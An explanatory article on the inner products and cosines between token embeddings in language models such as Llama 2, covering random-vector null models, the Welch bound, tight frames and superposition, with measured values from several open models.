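# Inner Products Between Token Embeddings: Telling Meaningful Associations from Random Background

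## What does an inner product between two token embeddings measure, and what values occur?

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the set of tokens it can read and write, the model stores a vector, an ordered list of numbers learned in training. The inner product of two such vectors is a single number that grows as they point more nearly in the same direction. In many models, most pairs of tokens have an inner product close to zero and a few have a much larger one. The large values often belong to tokens that a human reader would also call related, such as "queen" and "prince". People who study the internals of language models use this pattern as a rough guide to what a model has learned. It is less clear how far they can trust it, because tens of thousands of vectors in a few thousand dimensions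 overlap to some degree by chance.

Llama 2, which Meta released openly in July 2023, is a convenient example. Its 7-billion-parameter version has 32,000 tokens and works internally with vectors of 4,096 numbers (Wray, *Inside LLaMA 2*, 2023). The model's input embedding matrix has one row of 4,096 numbers for each token. For each input token, the model looks up the matching row, which is called the token embedding. Luisto points out in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) that this lookup ignores context, so "bank" starts from the same row in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and only the later layers adjust it.

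A second table, the output matrix, is used to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary from the model's internal state after its last layer. This state is a vector h, again 4,096 numbers long. The score of token i, called its logit, is the inner product of h with row i of the output matrix, which is the token's unembedding vector. Some models use the same matrix for input and output and are usually called tied, as in *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026). Llama 2 has two separate matrices. Wray calls each one a dictionary, which fits because each pairs every token with a vector. Each has nearly eight times as many vectors as dimensions.

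### A worked example in three dimensions

To get the inner product of two vectors, multiply their matching coordinates and add up the results:

v · w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_d w_d

The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself. Dividing v · w by the lengths of both v and w gives their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1.

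Suppose a toy model with three dimensions had stored "cup" as (2, 1, 2), "fork" as (1, 2, 2) and "tax" as (1, 2, −2). Then

- cup · fork = 2 + 2 + 4 = 8
- cup · tax = 2 + 2 − 4 = 0
- fork · tax = 1 + 4 − 4 = 1

All three vectors have length √9 = 3, so dividing their inner products by 3 × 3 gives cosines of 0.89, 0 and 0.11, or angles of about 27, 90 and 84 degrees. Doubling "fork" to (2, 4, 4) raises its inner product with "cup" to 16 but leaves the cosine at 0.89. A raw inner product therefore depends on both direction and length, while the cosine depends only on direction.

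Small cosines also mean less overlap than they seem to. If two vectors v and w of length 1 have an inner product of 0.1, then v ≈ 0.1w + 0.995u, where u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to w. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so w accounts for 1% of v by squared length, which is how statisticians usually measure explained variation. At a cosine of 0.2, the share is 4%. Luisto instead describes an inner product of 0.1 as one vector explaining 10% of the other.

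### Why researchers read these numbers

Inner products between token embeddings are useful partly because they are convenient to compute. Most ways of looking inside a model require running it on sample text, and the choice of text affects the result. Token embeddings are fixed once training ends, so one matrix multiplication compares every token with every other.

Inner products also suit the way these models work. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) observed that rotating a model's whole internal space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, doesn't change what the model does. An individual coordinate of an embedding, such as coordinate 17, therefore has no fixed meaning. Inner products do not have this problem, because rotation preserves lengths and angles.

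And the results look sensible. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a course notebook built on an older model with 50,257 tokens, lists the tokens with the largest inner products with " her". After " her" itself come " hers", " herself", "Her" and " she". (Capitals and leading spaces make separate tokens, so a good part of any such list consists of spelling variants.)

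Some evidence suggests that this order comes from the statistics of the training data. In *Probability Signature*, Yao and Xu (2025) trained small networks to add two increments, each between 11 and 20, to a number between 101 and 140. The embeddings of the increments fell into numerical order, with the cosine between two of them shrinking as the gap between the numbers grew. This matches the training data, in which neighbouring increments lead to similar distributions of totals. Yao and Xu then trained a language model with the Qwen2.5 architecture on parts of a large text collection. The statistics of the text matched the embeddings best for strongly similar pairs, which supports interpreting large inner products but leaves open whether small ones are meaningful.

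The argument is more direct for output vectors, because the model scores tokens by taking the inner product of its internal state with each of these vectors. Two tokens whose output vectors point the same way therefore receive similar scores from any internal state. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) examined output matrices with "no model inference and no input data" and concluded that the cosine between two output vectors reflects how far the model treats the tokens as interchangeable in context.

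Two tokens whose embeddings have a cosine near 1 get similar scores, but the cosines that usually occur constrain the scores only weakly. The gap between two tokens' scores is the inner product of h with the difference of their rows. For rows of length 1 and cosine c, that difference has length √(2 − 2c), which is 0.45 at a cosine of 0.9, 1.26 at 0.2 and 1.41 at zero. For the same h, the largest possible gap is therefore only 11% smaller at a cosine of 0.2 than at zero.

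Even a modest overlap can affect which word scores highest. Wray added the length-1 output vectors for "red", "green" and "big", each included once, and scored each word against the sum. The two colours scored about 1.25 and "big" scored 1.08. These scores imply an overlap of about 0.21 between the colours and about 0.04 between each colour and "big", so the colours scored higher because they overlap more with each other. Wray built this state by hand, so the example shows what an overlap could do in a running model but doesn't show it happening in one.

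A high cosine does not necessarily mean that two tokens are related in meaning. Miyashita warns that it may reflect a shared script or grammatical function, and found a clear case of shared script in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a group of 20 mostly Korean characters had an average pairwise cosine of 0.64.

### The Llama-2 survey

Wray's counts for Llama 2 are a useful starting point because they include the whole spread of values as well as the striking pairs. They come from *Statistical relationship between input and output token&lt;--&gt;vector dictionaries*, a short, single-author companion note to the tour. The note covers only one model, and Wray posted it with its code but without peer review.

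The code picks a random 5% of the vocabulary, 1,600 tokens, and takes the inner product of each with all 32,000 tokens. This gives about 51 million values, roughly a tenth of all possible pairs. These values are not independent. Each sampled token contributes 32,000 of them, so one unusual vector can affect thousands of values.

Inner products between token embeddings are typically small, with an average absolute value of 0.027 in the input dictionary and 0.048 in the output dictionary. They were positive for 81% of input pairs and 82% of output pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the vectors were spread evenly in all directions. Wray had the impression from casual inspection that inner products between English words were generally positive, and that those between English and foreign tokens, especially East Asian characters, were more often negative.

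For the input dictionary Wray also counted the larger values. The last two columns of numbers below are calculations from those counts.

| Inner product | Pairs found | Share of all pairs | Partners per token | Wray's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.1 | about 470,000 | 0.9% | about 290 | tall and sharp; cup and fork |
| above 0.2 | 15,540 | 0.03% | about 10 | short and long; daughter and girl; queen and prince |

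Wray takes values above 0.1 as a sign of mild association in meaning and part of speech, and finds the similarity more obvious above 0.2. The examples support this, but Wray chose them. Drawing pairs at random from the 470,000 and having someone who doesn't know their scores count how many look related would give much stronger evidence, but the note doesn't include such a test. With about 290 partners per token, it would be surprising if every pair were as clearly related as cup and fork.

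Wray writes that the many values around 0.03 "may to some degree represent noise". Wray then estimates from the averages how many dimensions each dictionary effectively uses, and compares the two dictionaries pair by pair.

These thresholds are raw inner products, so the cosines they correspond to depend on the vectors' lengths. In the input dictionary, squared length averaged 1.1 and varied little, so an inner product of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.18. The output vectors vary more, with an average squared length of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.33. For two output vectors with squared lengths one standard deviation above average, an inner product of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine of 0.13; for two that are one below, it corresponds to 0.23. Ranking output pairs by raw inner product will therefore favour long vectors.

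A later measurement by Guha makes a gross error in the survey's averages unlikely. Guha computed the cosines between all token embeddings in dozens of open models and reported the mean plus two standard deviations for each model. For Llama 2 7B, this figure is 0.0645. If the cosines follow a bell curve and, as Wray found, 81% of them are positive, their mean must be about 0.020 and their standard deviation about 0.022. The average cosine, ignoring sign, is then 0.024. Multiplying it by the average squared length of 1.1 gives an average inner product of 0.027, ignoring sign, which matches Wray's figure. The calculation is a weak check on the rare large values, because a bell curve is a poor guide to them.

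### Values in newer models

Guha also plotted histograms of the cosines for a range of open models. In many models, the values form a narrow peak just above zero, with a longer tail on the right than on the left. Pairs of variants of the same word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", account for much of the right tail. Related words with different spellings, such as "cat" and "dog", have less similar embeddings.

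The closest newer match to Wray's design appears in a paper on another subject. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, were building a text generator that works by removing noise from embeddings, and needed to know how crowded the embedding space is. They sampled 4,096 tokens from each of eight open models and compared them with the rest of the vocabulary, leaving out special tokens such as end-of-text markers. They used cosines throughout and did nothing to shift or clean the vectors first. Five of the eight models cover the range:

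| Model (input embeddings, from Jia and colleagues) | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Pairs between −0.1 and 0.1 | Neighbours above 0.3 per token | Average cosine of nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.016 | 0.020 | 99.88% | 1.8 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.021 | 99.91% | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B | 0.027 | 0.026 | 99.14% | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.030 | 98.80% | 12.3 | 0.49 |
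| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.030 | 0.042 | 94.84% | 5.0 | 0.43 |

The two papers' values match where they overlap. In the data of Jia and colleagues, the mean plus two standard deviations is 0.055 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.060 for Qwen3 8B, and Guha lists the same values.

So the 2023 picture broadly holds. Most values are near zero, with a slight lean to the positive side, and each token has a few close neighbours. But a percentage such as 99.14% can mislead because vocabularies are large. Nemotron has about 130,000 eligible tokens, so the remaining 0.86% still leaves each token with about 1,100 others whose inner product with it is above 0.1 or below −0.1. For about 14, it is above 0.2 or below −0.2.

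The cutoffs do not carry over between models. In Qwen3-8B, half of all tokens have no neighbour with an inner product above 0.21, so a pair at 0.2 would be about as close as many tokens get to any other. In Moonlight the corresponding figure is 0.48, so a pair at 0.2 is not unusually close.

In other models, the mean cosine is well above zero. Guha found a group of these, most of them small and nearly all of them tied, in which it is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. The group includes Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Luisto reports the same pattern in older models, where the average cosine between two input embeddings is 0.27 in GPT-2 (with a standard deviation of 0.054) and 0.44 in one version of BERT, a widely used model from 2018. A pair of tokens with a cosine of 0.2 would be among the closest few in ten thousand in Llama 2, but further apart than the average pair in GPT-2.

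### Three senses of "meaningful"

Calling an inner product meaningful can amount to any of three claims, and evidence for one of them does not settle the others.

It can be a claim that unrelated tokens would rarely produce a value this large. Testing that claim requires a null model, which specifies how inner products would be distributed if the tokens were unrelated. Wray's 15,540 pairs would be notable if the null model predicted ten, but not if it predicted fifteen thousand. The GPT-2 figures show that the choice of null model matters a great deal, since nearly every pair in GPT-2 would count as related under one centred on zero.

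Calling an inner product meaningful can mean that it is reproducible, so that the same two tokens stand out again in a model trained from a different random initialization, or in the other dictionary of the same model. An accident of one training run should not recur. A value that does recur might still reflect something as superficial as a shared alphabet.

It can also be a claim about use, meaning that the overlap affects what the model computes, so removing it would change the output. This is hard to establish for input embeddings because the model has no step that directly multiplies one by another. When its attention mechanism compares two positions in a text, the product includes a learned matrix between the two vectors, as Elhage and colleagues show by writing it out.

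In the toy example, if the learned matrix only flips the sign of the third coordinate, comparing "cup" with "fork" gives 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, and comparing "cup" with "tax" gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. So "cup" and "fork" have no effect on each other at this step despite their cosine of 0.89, while "cup" and "tax" interact strongly even though their embeddings are at right angles.

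## How large an inner product can chance alone produce?

The simplest null model gives each token an independent random vector of length 1. Every direction is equally likely, so the vectors are called isotropic. Because all lengths are 1, the inner product of two vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them, written z below.

### One pair of random vectors

Rotating two vectors v and w together leaves their inner product z unchanged, so we can place v along the first axis, as (1, 0, …, 0). Then z is the first coordinate of w, and we can find its mean and variance in three steps.

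1. The vector w is exactly as likely as its mirror image, in which the first coordinate has the opposite sign. Positive and negative values of z cancel, so the mean is 0.
2. The squares of the d coordinates of w add up to 1. No coordinate differs from the others, so each square averages 1/d.
3. Since the mean is 0, the variance of z is the average of z², which is exactly 1/d.

The standard deviation is therefore 1/√d. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 it is 1/64, or about 0.016.

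This result doesn't require a uniform choice of direction. In *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections*, Demski, Ustun and colleagues (2014) built word representations by adding up random vectors, and needed to know how much those vectors would overlap. They drew each coordinate independently from a distribution symmetric about zero, then scaled the vector to length 1. The variance of the inner product between two such vectors is a sum over all pairs of coordinates i and j. The terms with i different from j average to zero because positive and negative products are equally likely. The remaining d terms are (1/d)² each, so the variance is again 1/d.

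The full distribution of z comes from slicing the sphere. The points of the sphere whose first coordinate is z form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − z²) with one dimension fewer. Its surface area is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−2)/2). A thin slice also widens as the sphere curves away from the axis, by a factor of 1/√(1 − z²). Multiplying the two gives a probability density proportional to

(1 − z²)^((d−3)/2).

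In three dimensions the exponent is 0, so every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The value of 0.89 for "cup" and "fork" in the toy model would be unremarkable, since one random pair in 18 has a cosine at least that high. In 4,096 dimensions the exponent is about 2,000, and the density falls steeply on both sides of zero.

For small z, 1 − z² is close to e^(−z²), so the density is close to e^(−dz²/2), a normal curve with variance 1/d. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) plots the corresponding curve for angles, which is very close to normal with as few as five dimensions.

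### How quickly the tail falls

A simple geometric argument limits how often z can exceed a given value t. The vectors w with z above t form a cap on the sphere. Joining every point of the cap to the centre makes a solid cone with a rounded end, and the cone takes up the same share of the ball's volume as the cap takes up of the surface. As long as t is at most 0.71, the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − t²), centred at distance t along v. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius, so

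P(z > t) ≤ (1 − t²)^(d/2) ≤ e^(−dt²/2).

For t = 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions, this bound is about one in 780 million, while the exact density gives about one in 14 billion. Demski and colleagues used Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a much weaker bound because it uses only the variance. It guarantees that at most 2.4% of pairs have inner products beyond 0.1 in either direction.

The normal curve is also less reliable far from zero than near it. *The Price of Almost Navigability* (2026) proves that, at *a* standard deviations in *d* dimensions, the true and normal tails can differ by a factor that grows like the exponential of a constant times *a*⁴/*d*. Calculations from the exact density show that in 4,096 dimensions, the true probability at six standard deviations is about 7% below the normal value. In 256 dimensions, it is only half the normal value at 5.2 standard deviations. The normal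 curve is therefore a cautious approximation here, since it overestimates how often random vectors produce large values.

### The largest value among all pairs

A dictionary of N vectors contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which for 32,000 tokens is about 512 million. With so many pairs, some will have cosines that would be very surprising in a single pair. The largest is roughly the value t at which the expected number of pairs beyond t falls to one. Ignoring constant factors, this means solving

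N² (1 − t²)^((d−1)/2) = 1,

which gives t = √(1 − N^(−4/(d−1))). When ln N is small compared with d, this is approximately √(4 ln N / d). The number of vectors enters only through its logarithm, so multiplying a vocabulary of 32,000 by ten raises the largest chance cosine by only about 10%.

Because pairs share vectors, their cosines are not all independent, although this argument treats them as if they were. Cai and colleagues show that any two cosines are independent, even those of v with w and v with u. The three cosines among v, w and u are not, because if v is close to both w and u, then w and u cannot be far apart. The proof shows that this dependence hardly affects the maximum. If λ is the expected number of pairs above t, the probability that no pair exceeds t is within 64λ²/N of e^(−λ). For 32,000 vectors and λ = 1, that error is at most 0.002.

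Their limiting results depend on how ln N compares with d as both grow:

- If (ln N)/d tends to 0, every angle in the set approaches 90 degrees, including the smallest.
- If (ln N)/d tends to a positive constant β, the largest cosine approaches √(1 − e^(−4β)), which matches the formula above.
- If (ln N)/d grows without limit, the largest cosine approaches 1.

Token dictionaries are close to the first case, with (ln N)/d about 0.0025 for Llama 2. A sharper result applies when (ln N)/√d approaches a constant, in which case d·z² − 4 ln N + ln ln N, where z is the largest cosine, converges to a fixed distribution. The ln ln N term makes the typical maximum slightly smaller than √(4 ln N / d).

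These results hold in the limit and can be inaccurate for a particular set of vectors. Cai and colleagues simulated 50 vectors in 30 dimensions and found that their law for a fixed dimension fit the smallest angle poorly. The table below therefore gives both the simple formula and the median calculated from the exact density. The largest inner products in the table are measured by absolute value. The middle row uses the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, and the last row uses the size of Llama 2.

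| Dimensions | Vectors | Pairs | Standard deviation of one cosine | Largest cosine, simple formula | Largest cosine, median | Random pairs beyond three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4,096 | 8.4 million | 0.063 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 21,000 |
| 768 | 50,257 | 1.26 billion | 0.036 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 3.3 million |
| 4,096 | 32,000 | 512 million | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 1.4 million |

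The largest inner product varies little from one random dictionary to the next. For a dictionary the size of Llama 2's, it would lie between 0.091 and 0.101 nine times out of ten.

By the same formula, some pair of random vectors is likely to reach a cosine of t once there are about (1 − t²)^(−d/4) vectors. For t = 0.1 and 4,096 dimensions, this is roughly 29,500, slightly fewer than the number of tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. Demski and colleagues give a far larger number because they misquote the theorem's condition, writing N/e^d in place of (ln N)/d. Their formula would allow more than 10^1,700 vectors at the same tolerance. They are right that the number grows exponentially with the dimension, but for small t the exponent is about dt²/4, not d.

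### Measured values against the null model

Wray's counts for the input dictionary of Llama 2 far exceed what the null model predicts. An inner product of 0.1 in this dictionary corresponds to a cosine of about 0.09. Among the 51 million values that Wray computed, the null model predicts an average of about 0.14 above that level, so the most likely count is zero, but Wray found about 470,000. The 15,540 values above 0.2 are even less likely under the null model.

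The nearest neighbours of individual tokens also have larger cosines than chance would produce. One token has only N − 1 possible partners, so its largest cosine by chance is about √(2 ln N / d), or roughly 0.07 with 4,096 dimensions and 130,000 tokens. Jia and colleagues measured averages of 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.23 in Qwen3-8B. Both models have 4,096 dimensions and vocabularies of about this size or a little larger.

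So random directions do not explain the large values. But the null model could fail for reasons that have nothing to do with individual pairs, so its failure does not show that each of the 470,000 pairs is related.

### Three standard deviations

Researchers often use a quicker test that treats any cosine more than three standard deviations from zero as significant. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* to study why some retrievers, search systems that represent queries and passages as vectors, rank machine-written passages above human ones. They took pairs of passages with the same content, one written by a person and one rewritten by a language model, and subtracted the human passage's embedding from the rewritten one's. They then asked whether the average difference vector pointed the same way in different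 collections of text, and whether it matched the average difference between relevant and irrelevant passages.

The paper's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so three standard deviations is 0.108. Under the normal curve, only 0.27% of random pairs have inner products further from zero. The paper calls this threshold a "significance criterion" in an appendix but only a "descriptive reference" in the main text, where it acknowledges that real embeddings may have preferred directions.

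The rule is sound for a single comparison chosen in advance if the null model holds. False alarms also remain unlikely across a handful of comparisons. Huang and colleagues compared 12 distinct collections with the relevance direction, and with a 0.27% chance of a false alarm in each comparison, the chance of at least one is about 3%. Most of the cosines were above the threshold.

The rule is far too strict for one of the measurements, the average cosine over many pairs of difference vectors within each collection, because an average fluctuates much less than a single value. With 100 random vectors there are 4,950 pairs, and the standard deviation of their average cosine is 0.0005, compared with 0.036 for a single pair. A collection whose average fell below 0.108 could still be well outside the range of chance.

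Besides applying the three-standard-deviation threshold, Huang and colleagues ran a second test. They reversed the sign of each difference vector at random, recalculated their statistics, and repeated this 1,000 times. This keeps each vector's length and the line it lies along, but removes any consistent direction from human to machine text. No repetition matched any of the three overall statistics they tested, so each has a p-value of about 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 repetitions allow. This test is better evidence than the threshold because it uses the geometry of the actual embeddings.

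The rule produces too many false positives when applied to a whole dictionary. In a random dictionary the size of Llama 2's, 0.27% of the 512 million pairs, or about 1.4 million, would count as significant. Because any two cosines are independent, this count would vary by only about 1,200 between dictionaries. Each token would have about 86 "significant" partners, 43 of them with positive cosines. A reader looking through 43 random words for each token would probably find a few that seemed related to it.

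Choosing the pair after looking at the values causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose someone looks up the nearest neighbour of "cup" and then checks whether that cosine exceeds three standard deviations. The search has already compared "cup" with 31,999 other tokens, so this is not a single comparison. In a random dictionary of this size, practically every token would have a nearest neighbour that passes.

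The threshold has to rise with the number of pairs searched, which is the purpose of corrections for multiple comparisons. Cai and colleagues describe the problem as spurious correlation, a correlation between unrelated quantities that appears only because many were searched. For 50 vectors in 30 dimensions, they put the level that chance can reach at 0.615. The usual threshold of three standard deviations would be 0.55, so it would accept pairs that chance could easily produce. For a dictionary the size of Llama 2's, their formula gives a level of 0.098, though about one random dictionary in ten would still contain a positive cosine above it.

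### What the null model assumes

The calculations assume that the vectors have no preferred direction. If every vector leans slightly the same way, the cosines of unrelated pairs centre on a positive value instead of zero. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, separated this effect from that of dimension by drawing sets of 500 random vectors from seven distributions and analysing each set twice, once as generated and once with every coordinate shifted to mean zero and rescaled.

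Suppose the coordinates follow one of these distributions, a Poisson distribution with mean 3. The product of two independent coordinates then averages 3 × 3 = 9, and the square of one coordinate averages 12. In high dimensions, the cosine of two independent vectors is therefore close to 9/12, or 0.75. Centring removes the shift and brings the cosine back to around zero.

Trained embeddings can have such a lean too. Luisto reports an average cosine of 0.27 for GPT-2, which is more than seven standard deviations above zero under the null model.

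The smallest angle in a set can serve as a test for isotropy, since a preferred direction tends to push some vectors closer together. Cai and colleagues tried this on simulated data in up to five dimensions. When every coordinate was uniform between 0 and 1, so that all vectors pointed into the same corner of the space, the test rejected isotropy in 90.5% of runs in five dimensions. When coordinates were uniform between −1 and 1, which favours some directions but no single one overall, the test rejected isotropy in only 7.5%, barely above the 5% expected from chance. The test therefore misses some departures from isotropy. In a token dictionary, a single pair such as "cat" and "Cat" could also cause a rejection even if every other vector were random.

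The null model also assumes that every token is equally likely to have a close neighbour and that all vectors have length 1. Raw embeddings vary in length, and the inner product of two randomly oriented vectors has a standard deviation equal to the product of their lengths divided by √d. Cosines remove this dependence on length, but they do not make common and rare tokens equally likely to have close neighbours.

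Finally, the model assumes that the vectors are independent, the assumption that a researcher looking for associations wants to test. A cosine far outside the predicted range is evidence against the model as a whole, but it is evidence of a link between two particular tokens only if the other assumptions hold. The excess of positive input pairs in Llama 2 shows that at least one of those other assumptions fails there.

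## Why can unrelated tokens not all have an inner product of zero?

Unrelated tokens would ideally be orthogonal, meaning at right angles, with an inner product of zero. But d dimensions can hold only d mutually orthogonal nonzero vectors, so a larger dictionary would have some nonzero inner products even if someone chose every vector by hand. If one vector in an orthogonal set were a linear combination of the others, its inner product with itself would be zero, so it would have no length. The vectors must therefore be linearly independent, and d dimensions hold at most d linearly independent vectors.

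Suppose the first 4,096 of Llama 2's tokens had mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1, one for each dimension. These vectors would form a complete set of axes, so by Pythagoras's theorem, the squared inner products of any other length-1 vector with them would add up to exactly 1. The next token's vector could lie along one axis, with an inner product of 1 with that axis's token and 0 with the rest, or it could point evenly between all the axes, with an inner product of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of the 4,096 tokens.

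### The least possible overlap

The Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974, extends this argument to the whole dictionary. It applies to N vectors of length 1, where N is larger than d. It can be derived in four steps.

1. Make a table M with d rows and d columns. The entry in row a and column b is the sum, over all N vectors, of coordinate a times coordinate b.
2. Square every entry of M and add up the results. Rearranging the sums shows that this total equals the sum of (vᵢ · vⱼ)² over all ordered pairs of vectors, including each vector paired with itself.
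3. The diagonal entries of M are sums of squared coordinates. Every vector has length 1, so these d entries add up to N. Their squares have the smallest possible sum when all the entries equal N/d, and that sum is N²/d. The entries off the diagonal can only add to it.
4. Each vector paired with itself contributes 1, or N in all. The remaining N(N − 1) ordered pairs therefore have squared inner products that add up to at least N²/d − N, which is N(N − d)/d.

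Dividing by the number of pairs gives the smallest possible average square, and its square root is the smallest possible root-mean-square (RMS) overlap:

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same total from the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products. The largest overlap in a set is at least the RMS overlap, so the formula also sets a minimum for the largest overlap.

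The table compares this minimum with the RMS overlap of random vectors, 1/√d, for the three dictionary sizes used in the previous section. All values are calculated.

| Dimensions | Vectors | Smallest possible RMS overlap | RMS overlap of random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4,096 | 0.0605 | 0.0625 |
| 768 | 50,257 | 0.0358 | 0.0361 |
| 4,096 | 32,000 | 0.0146 | 0.0156 |

Random placement already makes the average squared inner product nearly as small as possible. For N tokens in d dimensions, the lowest possible average is (N − d)/(N − 1) times the average for random vectors. That is 13% lower for a vocabulary the size of Llama 2's and 1.5% lower for the smallest GPT-2. The difference shrinks as the vocabulary grows relative to the number of dimensions.

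### Ways to distribute the overlap

The derivation also shows that a dictionary reaches the minimum exactly when every diagonal entry of M equals N/d and every other entry is zero. Mathematicians call such a set a unit-norm tight frame. This condition fixes the total overlap, but the individual inner products can still differ. As Shi and colleagues illustrate, five vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon form a tight frame in two dimensions. Each has an inner product of 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the remaining two. The squares add up to 1.5 for each vector and 7.5 for all five, which equals the minimum of 5 × 3/2.

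A tight frame can leave most pairs with an inner product of exactly zero. For example, one could divide the 4,096 dimensions into 64 blocks of 64 and give each block 500 tokens, for 32,000 in all. Tokens in different blocks would be orthogonal, so 98.4% of pairs would have an inner product of zero. Within a block, the RMS inner product would be at least 0.117. If the tokens in each block formed a tight frame, the whole dictionary would reach the Welch minimum.

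So geometry requires a certain total amount of overlap, but not overlap between any particular unrelated pair. A dictionary could in principle confine the overlap to groups of related tokens. Llama 2's input dictionary is not arranged this way. If it were, its average absolute inner product would be about 0.002, but Wray measured 0.027.

An equiangular tight frame is the opposite extreme, in which every pair of vectors has the same absolute inner product. For example, three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have an inner product of −1/2 for each pair. In an equiangular tight frame the size of Llama 2's dictionary, every inner product would be either 0.0146 or −0.0146, whereas the largest in a random dictionary is about 0.095. Because the magnitudes would all be equal, only the signs could carry information about which tokens are related.

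An equiangular tight frame in d dimensions can have at most d(d + 1)/2 vectors. To see why, we can replace each vector v by the d × d table of products of its coordinates. The table is symmetric, so it has only d(d + 1)/2 independent entries. Multiplying the matching entries of the tables for v and w and adding the results gives (v · w)². When this value is the same for every pair of different vectors, and less than 1, the tables are linearly independent, so there can be no more tables than independent entries.

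The limit is about 8.4 million vectors in 4,096 dimensions and about 295,000 in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. Both are well above the vocabulary size. However, staying below the limit doesn't guarantee that such a frame exists. In four dimensions, the formula allows ten equiangular vectors, but the true maximum is six.

### Why overlap can reduce a model's error

A network could avoid overlap by giving vectors to only as many items as it has dimensions and ignoring the rest. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed why training often leads instead to what it calls superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that a network might represent.

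Their toy network receives a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h = Wx with only m dimensions, then tries to reconstruct it as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction, giving more weight to features labeled as important.

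Column i of W is the vector for feature i. Before the bias and the ReLU, the reconstructed value of feature i is its true value times the squared length of its vector, plus unwanted contributions, called interference, from every other active feature. Feature j contributes its value times the inner product of the vectors for features i and j.

Without the ReLU, the network always gave orthogonal vectors to the m most important features and dropped the others. With the ReLU, it still did this when most features were active at once. When Elhage and colleagues made the features active less often, a network with 20 features and five dimensions began to represent more than five features. It first arranged some of them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, then used more complicated arrangements.

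Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and their vectors are 1 and −1. If only the first is active, h = 1, and the network correctly estimates the second as ReLU(−h) = 0. An error occurs only when both features are active, because their vectors cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always outputting 0 for the other would give an error of p. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

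The saving depends on the ReLU, because the best linear readout of the same vector recovers only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes all negative interference. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it weakens the real signal. In the trained networks, longer vectors compensated for this. When several features are active, they can still cause errors that no readout could correct. For example, if three features have vectors 120 degrees apart and are equally active, the vectors add up to zero, which is the same internal state as when no feature is active.

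Elhage and colleagues found that, in a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, many features were grouped into regular shapes such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, with separate groups at right angles to each other. They suspected that this geometry was partly specific to the toy model, and said it was very unclear what would generalize to real networks.

Tokens are an extreme case of rare features, since each position in a text contains exactly one token. When the model looks up that token's embedding, no other embedding interferes, so overlap matters more directly on the output side, where the model scores every token at once.

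### Superposition with many features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a similar toy network to study scaling laws, the regular decline of a language model's prediction error, or loss, as the model grows. In what they call weak superposition, roughly m features have vectors of appreciable length and the network does not represent the others. Every feature has such a vector in strong superposition. They controlled the regime with weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks a network's weights. Reversing its sign pulled every vector towards length 1 and produced strong superposition.

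In the weak regime, the loss came mainly from features that were active but not represented, so it depended on how often those features occurred. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss fell roughly as 1/m^(α−1).

In the strong regime, the loss came from overlap between features. When feature j is active, it adds an error to feature i roughly equal to the square of their inner product. That square averages about 1/m when there are many more features than dimensions (m). Liu and colleagues tested networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, using three patterns of feature frequency. In every case the loss fell approximately as 1/m, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. The loss fell faster when a few features were far more common than the rest.

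In networks with 1,000 features and m dimensions, where m ranged from 10 to 100, the more common features had vectors longer than 1. There were roughly m²/2 of these vectors, close to the limit for an equiangular tight frame, and their mean squared overlap was close to the Welch minimum. Less common features overlapped more, in some cases almost completely.

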